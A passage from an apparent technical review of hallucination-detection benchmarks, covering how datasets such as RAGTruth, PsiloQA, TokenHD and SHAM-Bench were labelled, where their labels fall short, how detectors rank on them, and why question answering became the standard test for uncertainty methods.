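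Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, use FAVABench as one of their tests. They count 902 English items, with text from three models, and describe the labels as human annotations supported by external knowledge. They ignore the six error types because most models can't detect errors by type, and score only whether a detector finds the spans. But their table of datasets lists FAVABench as synthetic text with automatic labels. That description fits FAVA's training data, in which language models inserted errors of each type into responses, so the table probably describes that data by mistake.

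*FaithBench* (2024) focuses on difficult cases, using articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed on. The articles come from a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that ranks language models by how often their summaries hallucinate. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the dataset has 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. Human annotators marked spans and gave their reasons. Besides "consistent" and "hallucinated", they could choose "questionable" or "benign", because people differ in what they perceive as a hallucination.

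Detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on *FaithBench*, partly because the builders chose articles on which detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one is right, so if they disagreed on every item in a set, their average accuracy would be 50%, however good they were elsewhere. The builders acknowledge that the rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. Later detectors have done better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports 84% balanced accuracy for the reasoning model o3-mini with a prompting method called FaithJudge. *FaithBench* itself does not use the spans to score detectors, so neither figure shows whether a detector can locate an error.

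Mu-SHROOM, a dataset from the SemEval 2025 competition, covers 14 languages, including Arabic and Swedish. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The organizers selected 200 Wikipedia pages and, for each one, wrote a question that the page could answer. Models then answered without seeing the page. The organizers picked answers that were fluent and relevant but appeared to contain hallucinations. Rykov and colleagues list 1,902 labelled test items and 499 validation items, with answers from 38 models. Most languages have about 150 test items, while Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi have about 100 each.

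Mu-SHROOM's annotators could consult any Wikipedia page, so its labels are closer to judgements of truth than RAGTruth's are. An annotator who found a detail confirmed on any page would have no reason to mark it. Checking an answer also takes more work, because the annotator has to find the right page first. In the Chinese portion, up to six people marked each answer, so the dataset can record the share of annotators who chose each label.

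Liu, Chen and colleagues think that marking spans is the wrong task for people, partly because it encourages them to skim. They instead had 40 participants rewrite the 150 Chinese test answers, using Google or GPT-4o to check facts, while a word processor recorded the changes. Every deleted word was labeled as a hallucination. In one answer, the model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film by the director David Sandberg and said it won the Palme d'Or. The participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but the sentence no longer applied once the title had changed. Participants who rewrite answers don't need a special rule for such cases, but any words they delete for style are also labeled as hallucinations.

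### PsiloQA: questions, answers and labels from models

Human labels are slow to collect, and more so in 14 languages. Rykov and colleagues built PsiloQA, which covers the same languages as Mu-SHROOM, with hardly any human work. The text is natural in the sense that nobody asked the models to make mistakes. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A program picks a random Wikipedia passage, and GPT-4o writes three questions of varying difficulty about it, each with a reference answer.
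2. Other models, 24 in all, answer the questions without the passage. They have to rely on memory, so they often get facts wrong.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and puts tags around the words that don't agree with them. Its instructions discourage it from marking a whole answer when only part of it is wrong.
4. Filters remove faulty items. Simple rules catch unmatched tags, empty spans, and cases where GPT-4o changed the answer while copying it. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, removes refusals, subjective questions, and questions that make no sense without the passage.

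The filters removed 6,575 items and left 63,792 for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. English has almost 23,000 items, and German, the smallest set, has about 1,500. About 14,000 answers contain no hallucination, and the remaining 80% or so contain at least one. Most of those have a single hallucinated span, usually under five words long.

Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $535, or under one cent per answer. They estimate that the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer. They also had three people label 100 of the English test items, and GPT-4o's spans overlapped with the human spans about as much as the three people's spans overlapped with each other.

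GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers, then marked the other models' answers against them. If it misread a passage when writing a question, the reference answer would be wrong, and it might repeat the mistake when marking. The other models also never saw the source passage, so GPT-4o could label a true detail from elsewhere as a hallucination just because the passage doesn't mention it.

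### TokenHD: errors in mathematics

In mathematics there is often no passage to check against. The error may be a wrong sum or a step that doesn't follow, and someone has to work through the solution to find it. TokenHD, a method by Min, Pang and colleagues that appeared in May 2026, uses models to find these errors and trains small detectors on the resulting token labels.

The problems came from three mathematics collections, and GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each. Four other models then acted as critics: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each critic had to find every error in a solution and copy the faulty text exactly.

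Critics often copied inexactly, for instance by changing the format of a formula, and a program can't label tokens from a quotation that doesn't occur in the solution. On average, only 64% of the quotations matched, ranging from 27% for the small DeepSeek model to 96% for GPT-4.1. The pipeline therefore gives o4-mini the solution and the faulty quotations, and o4-mini looks for the passage that each quotation came from. A program checks whether each result occurs word for word in the solution and sends back any that don't, for up to three rounds. This restoration step raised the share of matching quotations to 98%. The check guarantees that the restored text is in the solution, but not that it is the passage the critic meant to quote.

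Each critic examines a solution several times. The pipeline averages its verdicts on each token, and then combines the four critics. If $\bar a_i^{(k)}$ is the average verdict of critic $k$ on token $i$, the combined score is:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\, \bar a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k = 1$$

Min, Pang and colleagues weighted the critics so that the resulting scores were as close as possible to those of stronger models on a small sample of solutions. They found that with the simplest choice, a weight of 0.25 for every critic, the weaker critics made the labels worse. The chosen weights raised agreement with the stronger models, measured by F1 on faulty solutions, from 60 to 78 out of 100.

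The learned weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for the fourth critic. A token that o4-mini flags every time therefore scores at least about 0.60, above the usual cut-off of 0.5, and a token it never flags scores at most about 0.40. So whenever o4-mini is consistent, it alone determines the binary label. The other critics still affect training because the detector trains on the scores themselves, not on binary labels. Detectors trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse.

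The pipeline then discards any solution in which no token scores at least 0.5, and adds a small number of correct solutions. This leaves about 49,000 solutions for training. Most of their tokens are sound, so a detector could do well in training by giving every token a low score. To prevent this, the training procedure weights the error on each hallucinated token by the share of sound tokens, and the error on each sound token by the share of hallucinated tokens. In a solution of 100 tokens with 5 hallucinated, each hallucinated token gets a weight of 0.95 and each sound token gets 0.05. The two groups then have equal total weight, since 5 × 0.95 and 95 × 0.05 are both 4.75.

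The test labels come from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, which were too expensive to use on the training data. They follow the same steps, and their scores get equal weight. If each model gave a single verdict, a token marked by only one would average exactly 0.5 and count as sound, so both would have to mark a token for it to count as hallucinated.

Min, Pang and colleagues split the test solutions into two groups. Faulty solutions have at least one hallucinated token, and clean ones have none and also reach the right final answer. A solution with a wrong final answer but no marked token belongs to neither group, so the test leaves out the errors that GPT-5 and o3 failed to find. On faulty solutions the score is token F1. On clean ones, where F1 would be no use because there is nothing to find, it is the percentage of tokens that the detector correctly leaves alone. These are the results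 on Math-500, a standard set of mathematics problems:

| Model | F1 on faulty solutions | Tokens left alone in clean solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5, one of the two labellers | 86.7 | 99.7 |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, on faulty solutions. On correct solutions it does worse, wrongly flagging 5.2% of tokens against 0.2% for QwQ-32B, or about 26 tokens against one in a 500-token solution. Someone who checks mostly correct solutions might well prefer QwQ-32B. The 8B detector is a better compromise, with a slightly higher F1 and only 1.3% of tokens flagged in correct solutions. Both detectors also need much less compute than QwQ-32B because they score the tokens directly without writing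 out their reasoning.

GPT-5 scored only 86.7 against labels that it had helped to make, because it and o3 did not always mark the same tokens. Both are OpenAI models. So are o4-mini, which has most of the weight in the training labels, and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the solutions. Part of the agreement between TokenHD and the test labels may therefore come from tendencies that these models share. Min, Pang and colleagues had people rate a sample of the labels for accuracy and completeness, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. The ratings averaged 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. Rating finished labels is a weaker check than marking the solutions from scratch, because people who see the labels first may overlook errors that the labels missed.

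The written rules for what to mark aren't entirely consistent either. One rule tells annotators to mark both an error and any later error it causes. Another, for ambiguous steps, tells them to mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake. If a response miscalculates the gap between Curie's two prizes and then correctly halves it, the halved figure is a hallucination under the first rule but may not be under the second.

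The detectors' performance depends on which model's errors they were trained on. The 8B version, when trained only on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, scored 64.6 on that model's faulty solutions to Math-500 but 41.4 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini solutions and code to the training data raised the Gemini score only to 42.5, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's solutions probably doesn't fully explain the gap. By contrast, the F1 on faulty answers to Code-Elo, a set of programming problems, rose from 49.4 to 73.6 once the training data included code.

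Min, Pang and colleagues also tested whether knowing where the errors are helps a model to fix them. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to three more attempts at each problem it had got wrong. It corrected 16.9% of the problems when told only that its answer was wrong, 19.9% when shown the errors TokenHD had highlighted, and 20.3% when shown those marked in the test labels, so even the test labels helped only modestly.

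### The datasets side by side

In this table, the rate is the share of whatever unit each dataset's builders counted. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Dataset | Text | Labelled by | Evidence for the labels | A positive label means | Size | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaDes, by Liu and colleagues | Altered Wikipedia passages | Crowd workers | The original passage | The new words change the meaning | 10,954 items | 54.5% of judged spans |
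| Translations, by Zhou and colleagues | Output of two translation systems | Three bilingual annotators | Source and reference translation | No support in the source | 250 source sentences | 11% and 18% of tokens |
| Summaries, by Zhou and colleagues | Output of four summarization systems | Annotators for Maynez and colleagues | The article | No support in the article | 500 articles | 38% to 53% of tokens |
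| *RAGTruth* | Answers, business overviews and summaries by six models | Two annotators per response | The context that the model had | Conflict with the context, or no support in it | 17,790 responses | 43.1% of responses |
| FAVABench, as Rykov and colleagues describe it | Responses by three models | Human annotators | External knowledge | An error of one of six types | 902 items | – |
| *FaithBench* | Summaries by ten models | Human annotators | The article | Inconsistent with the article; two grey-area labels | 750 summaries | – |
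| Mu-SHROOM, as Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it | Answers by 38 models in 14 languages | Several annotators per answer | All of Wikipedia | Most annotators marked it (hard label) | 2,401 labelled answers | – |
| PsiloQA, by Rykov and colleagues | Answers by 24 models in 14 languages | GPT-4o | Wikipedia passage and reference answer | Inconsistent with either | 70,044 answers | About 80% of answers |
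| TokenHD, by Min, Pang and colleagues | Solutions to mathematics problems | Four critics; GPT-5 and o3 for the tests | The problem and the models' own reasoning | A wrong calculation, inference or fact | About 49,000 training solutions | – |

Few of these rates estimate how often models hallucinate in normal use. HaDes deliberately balanced its labels, Mu-SHROOM picked answers that looked wrong, and PsiloQA had models answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. Neither RAGTruth nor Zhou and colleagues checked outputs for errors before including them, so their rates come closest, but only for those tasks and for systems that are now several years old.

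## How far can token and span labels be trusted?

Two people labelled every response in RAGTruth. *RAGTruth* reports a "consistency rate" between them of 91.8% for responses and 78.8% for spans. The response figure overstates how well they agreed on errors, because two people who marked different errors in the same response would both have called it hallucinated. The span figure depends on how closely two spans must match to count as consistent.

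Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for that. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In RAGTruth, 43.1% of responses contain a hallucination. Two people who each flagged that share at random would agree on about 51% of responses (0.431² + 0.569²). If that is the chance rate, the response-level kappa is about 0.83, which is high.

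*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes a dataset in which three annotators marked each response, after a pilot round that led the researchers to revise their guidelines. The annotators looked for the smallest spans that would have to change for the response to agree with its source. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was only between 0.39 and 0.55 across three tasks. It was calculated for agreement only on whether a response contained any hallucination, so unclear span boundaries can't explain the disagreement.

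Mu-SHROOM's soft labels record disagreement between annotators, but they can't reveal an error that most annotators chose to ignore. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag misspellings, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", then dropping the instruction because the labels often left such errors unmarked. RAGTruth's definitions, however, list misspelled names as evident conflicts. A detector that flags them would therefore gain points on RAGTruth and often lose points on Mu-SHROOM.

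Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a RAG benchmark with sentence labels and reports that, after two rounds of training, its annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, the accuracy when two agreed would have been at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 92%. The difference is small, but we would expect it if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

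### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

RAGTruth matters more than most datasets because it has few substitutes. Furumai and colleagues know of no other public RAG benchmark with human span labels fine enough for token-level tests. Two later projects relabelled parts of RAGTruth, and both found many errors that the original annotators had not marked.

Blue Guardrails released the first, RAGTruth++, in 2025. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 answers and summaries from the test set, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. The second, RAGTruth-Enhance, covers the whole test set, including the restaurant overviews. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,675 responses, and it flagged the 1,546 (58%) where its output disagreed with the original labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged response and settled their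 disagreements by discussion. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original and 3.1 times as many spans.

The original annotators had marked no hallucinations in 676 of the flagged responses. If the review cleared none of the responses they had marked, the share of responses marked as containing a hallucination rose from about 37% to about 62%.

Some of the new spans mark errors that the earlier annotators overlooked. One article reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model's summary gave the figures as "100 passengers and 5 crew". Yu and colleagues classify a quarter of the 3,540 added spans as numerical or logical inconsistencies like this one, 39% as unsupported generalizations, and 18% as inferences stated as fact. An annotator could have noticed many of the generalizations and inferences but accepted them as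 fair paraphrases, so the increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as better attention.

The audit also has weaknesses. The 1,129 responses that the model did not flag kept their old labels, so any error that both the model and the original annotators missed is still unmarked. The researchers checked 70 of these responses and found over 98% of the labels accurate, though a sample of 70 can't rule out an error rate of several percent. They also used the new labels to test their own detector, which splits a response into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each one. Labels that a model helped to find may favor a detector that also relies on a model. RAGTruth++ is a fairer test because other people labelled it, and their detector also came first on it.

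Missing labels lower the measured precision of detectors that find the unlabeled errors. Suppose that all 865 spans in RAGTruth++ are real errors of equal length, and that they include the original 86. Tested on the old labels, a perfect detector would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 86/865, for an F1 of 0.18, while a detector that reproduced the old labels exactly would have an F1 of 1. On the new labels, the perfect detector would have an F1 of 1 and the other detector 0.18.

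LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, comes close to the second case. On RAGTruth++, its precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.14, so most of what it flagged was an error, but it missed most of the errors. On RAGTruth-Enhance, its precision was 0.73 and its recall was 0.29. It may have learned to miss the same errors the annotators missed.

### SHAM-Bench

Before SHAM-Bench, most span-level tests covered a single task. Huang and Lane published it in October 2026, combining six human-labelled datasets into one test of 6,461 examples with a common format:

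| Task | Datasets | Examples | Share of words hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering from supplied passages | RAGTruth | 875 | 4% |
| Data-to-text writing | RAGTruth | 900 | 4% |
| Summarization | FaithBench, RAGTruth, Zhou and colleagues | 3,640 | 29% |
| Translation | Zhou and colleagues | 479 | 14% |
| Biographies | HalluEntity, the entity labels by Yeh and colleagues | 152 | 23% |
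| Open questions | FAVABench, Mu-SHROOM (English) | 415 | 21% |

Combining the datasets required converting FaithBench's grey-area labels to yes or no. HalluEntity, FAVABench and Mu-SHROOM had no source text attached, so GPT-5 searched for evidence for each example. The detectors may therefore have had different evidence from the annotators, which could be one reason why no detector did well on FAVABench. The best of the main results there was 0.327, and FAVA, the detector developed alongside FAVABench, scored only 0.235.

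Huang and Lane tested seven detectors. Two of them, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge whole sentences, so they have no span scores. The other five are:

- the RAGTruth model, a version of Llama 2 13B that learned from RAGTruth's human labels and writes out the hallucinated text;
- LettuceDetect, a much smaller model that learned from the same labels;
- FAVA, which learned from Wikipedia-based passages with inserted errors;
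- the PsiloQA model, which learned from GPT-4o's labels on the English part of PsiloQA;
- GPT-5-mini, with a prompt and reasoning switched on but no special training.

The overall score is the plain average of the six task scores. The last column below averages the published scores for only the four tasks that contain no RAGTruth examples.

| Detector | Overall span F1 | RAGTruth question answering | Mu-SHROOM | Average without RAGTruth |
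|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.518 | 0.865 | 0.435 | 0.367 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.642 | 0.460 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.695 | 0.463 | 0.306 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.239 | 0.072 | 0.556 | 0.344 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini's overall score fell from 0.498 to 0.425. Reasoning made a larger difference for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, raising its score from 0.298 to 0.442. An automatic method for improving the prompts had mixed results, perhaps because it had only five examples per task.

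### Why trained detectors transfer badly

The RAGTruth model scored 0.865 on answers from its own dataset and 0.435 on Mu-SHROOM. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because most RAGTruth answers contain no marked error, and a detector apparently gets a perfect score on those if it flags nothing. Comparing detectors on the same examples avoids this problem. The RAGTruth model beat GPT-5-mini by 0.26 on the RAGTruth answers but lost to it by 0.21 on Mu-SHROOM. LettuceDetect also beat GPT-5-mini on the RAGTruth answers and lost to it on Mu-SHROOM.

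GPT-5-mini's scores also varied the least across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth model and 0.21 for LettuceDetect.

Huang and Lane think that trained detectors reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. Most of RAGTruth's training summaries have few or no hallucinated words, and the model trained on them flags few words wherever it is used. That suits RAGTruth's own test summaries, where 3% of words are hallucinated, but not those from Zhou and colleagues, where the rate is 47%. The PsiloQA model flags too many words. By Huang and Lane's count, 96% of its training examples contain a hallucination, compared with about 80% of PsiloQA as a whole. On restaurant overviews its average precision was 0.05, so nearly everything it flagged there was not labeled as hallucinated. On biographies its recall was 0.99 and its precision was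 0.24.

The precision and recall figures only partly fit this account. On Mu-SHROOM, the RAGTruth model had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.37, whereas a detector that flagged too little would have low recall and high precision. LettuceDetect learned from the same data as the RAGTruth model, yet on the summaries from Zhou and colleagues it reached a recall of 0.75, against 0.42 for the RAGTruth model, and outscored GPT-5-mini. So the type of model or the way it marks errors must matter as well as the training data.

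Huang and Lane compared the hallucination rates in the training sets with the rates that the detectors predicted. A direct test would be to train the same detector several times on data with different hallucination rates. Datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling rules, and any of these differences could hurt a detector trained on only one dataset. Their advice is still sensible: training data should include enough hallucinations to learn from, but should also reflect how often they occur where the detector will be used.

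### The spans that GPT-5-mini missed

Token F1 penalizes differences in span boundaries, so Huang and Lane also counted how many of the marked spans GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped at all. The count was 7,542 of 10,066, or 74.9%. When GPT-5-mini's spans were too long, they were over by 23 words on average, and when they were too short, they were under by 31.

In the source text for one FaithBench example, 60% of all University of Mississippi students and about 55% of its undergraduates come from Mississippi. The summary describes the student body as "55% undergraduate". GPT-5-mini flagged everything the annotators had marked, but it flagged three times as much text in total, which gave it a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. It scored a perfect 1 at the sentence level.

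That left 2,524 spans with no overlap. GPT-5.4 sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4's categories are right, about 1,600 of the missed spans, or 16% of all marked spans, have doubtful labels. However, no expert checked the categories, and Huang and Lane describe them as approximate. The first category is also very broad. It includes text that the source supports, acceptable paraphrases, "modest" inferences, duplicate spans, stray fragments, and cases where the detector found the real problem but marked it in a different place. Some of those labels are wrong, and others are debatable.

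The evaluation may also be biased towards the detector, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI and may agree about which inferences are fair. People could judge a few hundred of the spans, without seeing the detector's output, to show how serious this bias is.

The analysis covers only spans that annotators marked and the detector did not, so it can reveal unnecessary labels but not missing ones. The relabelling of RAGTruth mostly found missing labels. Human span labels therefore seem to contain both kinds of mistake, and either kind can cause a detector's correct prediction to be scored as an error.

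### Do the rankings survive?

Huang and Lane did not check the quality of the original labels. They acknowledge that it varies widely, but think this is unlikely to affect the ranking of the detectors across the whole benchmark. This would be reasonable if the mistakes were random, because over thousands of examples they would lower every detector's score without giving any detector much of an advantage.

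But annotators also have habits, which a detector trained on their labels can learn. If RAGTruth's annotators tended to overlook generalizations, a detector that learned to overlook them too would score well on RAGTruth's test set. GPT-5-mini, which wasn't trained on these labels, would lose precision each time it flagged a generalization the annotators had missed, so their mistakes would affect how the detectors rank.

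Huang and Lane say that RAGTruth supplies 2,675 of the 6,461 examples, about 41%, which gives an advantage to detectors trained on its data. The overall score is an average over tasks, and RAGTruth supplies all the examples for two of the six tasks and a quarter of the summaries, so it accounts for about 37% of that score.

The effect is large enough to change the ranking. The RAGTruth model leads GPT-5-mini by 0.020 overall, but GPT-5-mini leads by 0.093 when the RAGTruth examples are removed. The PsiloQA model scores less than half as high as the RAGTruth model overall, but comes within 0.023 of it without those examples. Scoring whole sentences also puts GPT-5-mini first, even with the RAGTruth examples included. It scores 0.691, while LettuceDetect and the RAGTruth model tie at 0.638.

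The RAGTruth model may have come first because it is good at the kinds of text it was trained on, rather than because of bad labels. But the ranking depends on which datasets are included, so it isn't robust. GPT-5-mini is the best-supported choice for general use, as it came first among the five on four of the six sets of examples from outside RAGTruth. The three trained detectors below it are only 0.023 apart without RAGTruth, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

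Another problem is that much of the benchmark's text is old. Another 38% of the examples come from Zhou and colleagues, who used summaries and translations produced by systems that predate today's chatbots. Huang and Lane accept that the errors in these examples differ significantly from those of modern models. Together with RAGTruth, whose responses are from 2023, these examples make up about 80% of the benchmark.

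### Labels from models

Human-labelled benchmarks soon go out of date as people stop using the models that wrote the responses. A language model can label new responses within days, which makes it possible to keep a benchmark current. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with responses from three newer models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and uses Qwen2.5-32B to mark the unsupported spans under RAGTruth's original rules. New labels are especially useful for detectors that use a model's internal states, because these detectors need labelled responses from the model they monitor.

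In the extended set, however, humans labelled the older models' responses and a language model labelled the newer models' responses, so a difference in hallucination rate between an old model and a new one could come from the change of labeller. The labelling model also belongs to the same family as two of the three newer models, so it may share their misreadings and miss the resulting errors.

A model can check its own labels for contradictions with little extra work. For *RAGBench* (2024), GPT-4-turbo judged each response as a whole and then sentence by sentence. If it called a response supported but found no support for one of the sentences, it had to label the response again, up to three times. Fewer than 2% of the labels still conflicted after this, mostly because some sentences were only partly supported. This kind of check removes careless mistakes, but it can't detect a misreading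 that the model repeats every time.

Comparing a model's labels with human labels is a stronger test. Rykov and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA with those of three people, using intersection over union and average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds.

| Comparison | Intersection over union | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of people | 76.8% | 80.1% |
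| GPT-4o against the three people combined | 71.0% | 84.3% |

The rows are not quite comparable. For the first measure, the researchers counted any character that at least one of the three people had marked, which makes the human spans longer and probably counts against GPT-4o. For the second, they averaged the three people's labels, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes and probably helps GPT-4o. The figures are still good evidence for GPT-4o's labels on short English answers when the right passage is available, but the researchers did not check the other 13 languages.

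Training on these labels had mixed results. The PsiloQA model outscored both detectors trained on RAGTruth's human labels when tested on Mu-SHROOM. But PsiloQA's answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so the similarity of the text may explain this result better than the quality of the labels. The PsiloQA model did badly on nearly everything from RAGTruth, which may have more to do with the high share of hallucinated answers in its training data than with the quality of GPT-4o's labels.

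Labels written by a model are a more serious problem in testing, because a detector then scores well by agreeing with that model. If the detector catches an error the model missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm and the detector loses precision. Human annotators miss errors too, as RAGTruth shows, but their oversights are less likely to match those of a detector built on a model similar to the labeller. Having a model propose errors and people decide on them, as Yu and colleagues did, recovers many of the errors that tired annotators miss. People would still have to read a good sample of the unflagged responses from scratch to find the errors that the model misses too.

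## Why did question answering become the standard test?

Most tests of uncertainty methods avoid the cost of span labels by using questions that already have reference answers. Question answering became the usual test only around 2023. Earlier researchers had tried translation, where it is harder to say what counts as wrong.

### From translation to question answering

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) tested uncertainty scores for whole outputs on translation and speech recognition. They trained ten copies of a translation model for each language pair and six copies of a speech model, each from a different random starting point. They combined the copies' probabilities to calculate how uncertain each output was.

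For translations, they measured quality with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human reference translation. They replaced the outputs with the references one by one, from most to least uncertain, and recorded how quickly the average BLEU rose. If the uncertainty score is good, the bad translations are replaced first and BLEU rises faster than it would with replacements in random order. They summarized this curve with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0% for an uninformative score and 100% for a perfect one.

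The best ratio was 46% for English to German and 39% for English to French, compared with 66% to 72% on three sets of speech recordings. Malinin and Gales attributed the difference to how hard it is to define a bad translation. A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low BLEU score, so the test penalizes the uncertainty score if the model was rightly confident in that translation. A recording has only one correct transcription, so counting the wrong words is an objective measure. They also tried to detect individual wrong tokens, but only in speech, because in translation a valid synonym or change of word order would count as an error. They thought human ratings would test translation better but cost more.

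Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used free-form question answering instead, in which the model writes its own answer rather than picking one from a list. They chose it because it is difficult and important, and because the truth is easier to establish without expensive human evaluation than in "more nebulous tasks like summarisation". They also note that most earlier research had depended on proprietary models, expensive training or human evaluation, which many academic groups could not afford. Kadavath and others had already used questions to study uncertainty in a 2022 paper, the source of P(True), one of the methods Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar compared with their own. This method involves asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and using the probability of the reply "True" as the score.

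Ielanskyi and colleagues list the test tasks in 14 papers on uncertainty in generated text, 11 of which used question answering. The other three are two translation studies from 2020 and a 2023 study of fact verification, so only one of the 12 papers from 2023 or later did not use question answering. The list is a selection and simplifies a little. For example, it gives only question answering for Farquhar and colleagues, who also tested arithmetic problems and biographies.

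### The datasets

Researchers built the usual datasets for other purposes, mostly to test whether programs could understand a text or find an answer.

| Dataset | Questions | Original purpose | Typical reference answer | Passage in uncertainty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Reading comprehension | A word or very short phrase | Withheld |
| Natural Questions, in the NQ-Open version | Real Google searches | Answering questions without a supplied text | A short phrase | None |
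| SQuAD 1.1 | Questions about Wikipedia passages | Reading comprehension | A phrase from the passage | Withheld by Farquhar and colleagues |
| CoQA | Conversations about a paragraph | Conversational question answering | Some short, some longer | Supplied by Kuhn and colleagues |
| BioASQ | Life sciences | An annual biomedical competition | A phrase or sentence | Withheld |
| SVAMP | Elementary-school arithmetic problems | Testing whether models can solve simple word problems | A number | Not needed, since the problem gives the quantities |

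TriviaQA is the most familiar of these in uncertainty research. It has 95,000 question-answer pairs, according to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a comparison of 21 uncertainty methods. In one pair, the question is which Oscar-nominated film had "You Sexy Thing" as its theme song, and the reference answer is "The Full Monty".

Whether the model sees a passage affects what a wrong answer means. Kuhn and colleagues gave the model the passage for CoQA but not for TriviaQA. Their largest model, Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT, answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly and 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions. Mistakes on both tests are scored the same way, although a mistake on CoQA often means that the model misread the passage, while one on TriviaQA means that it failed to recall a fact.

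Withholding a passage can also make a question unclear, because its writer may have assumed the reader had the passage. The filters for PsiloQA removed such questions. Farquhar and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for SQuAD, so some of the wrong answers in their test may come from unclear questions.

### How a test works

Most tests with sampled answers follow the same steps:

1. The model writes one answer for marking. This should be close to the best it can do, so researchers use a setting with little randomness.
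2. The model answers the same question several more times, usually ten, with more randomness.
3. The uncertainty method turns these samples, or their probabilities, into a single score.
4. A correctness function compares the answer from the first step with the reference and marks it right or wrong.
5. After doing this for every question, the researchers calculate the AUROC.

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and it picks unlikely ones more often as the temperature rises. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 on both datasets. At lower temperatures the samples were too similar to reveal much uncertainty. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. They tried up to 20 samples per question and found little benefit beyond 10.

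Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a particular answer from scores for a question, which measure how likely the model is to answer it unreliably. In this procedure, the spread of ten samples is a score for the question, but the label applies to one answer. Suppose a model names the right river in half of its samples and a wrong river in the other half. Its uncertainty score is the same whichever river it names in the answer being marked, so whether a high score counts as a success or a false alarm depends on chance. Even a perfect measure of spread would therefore usually have an AUROC below 1.

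### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in the same paper. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it increases as the probability is divided among more outcomes. For the possible answers $s$ to a question $x$, it is:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\ln p(s \mid x)$$

The difficulty is that this formula treats every wording as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

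| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy before grouping | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy after grouping by meaning | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Both sets have the same three probabilities, so their ordinary entropy is the same:

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

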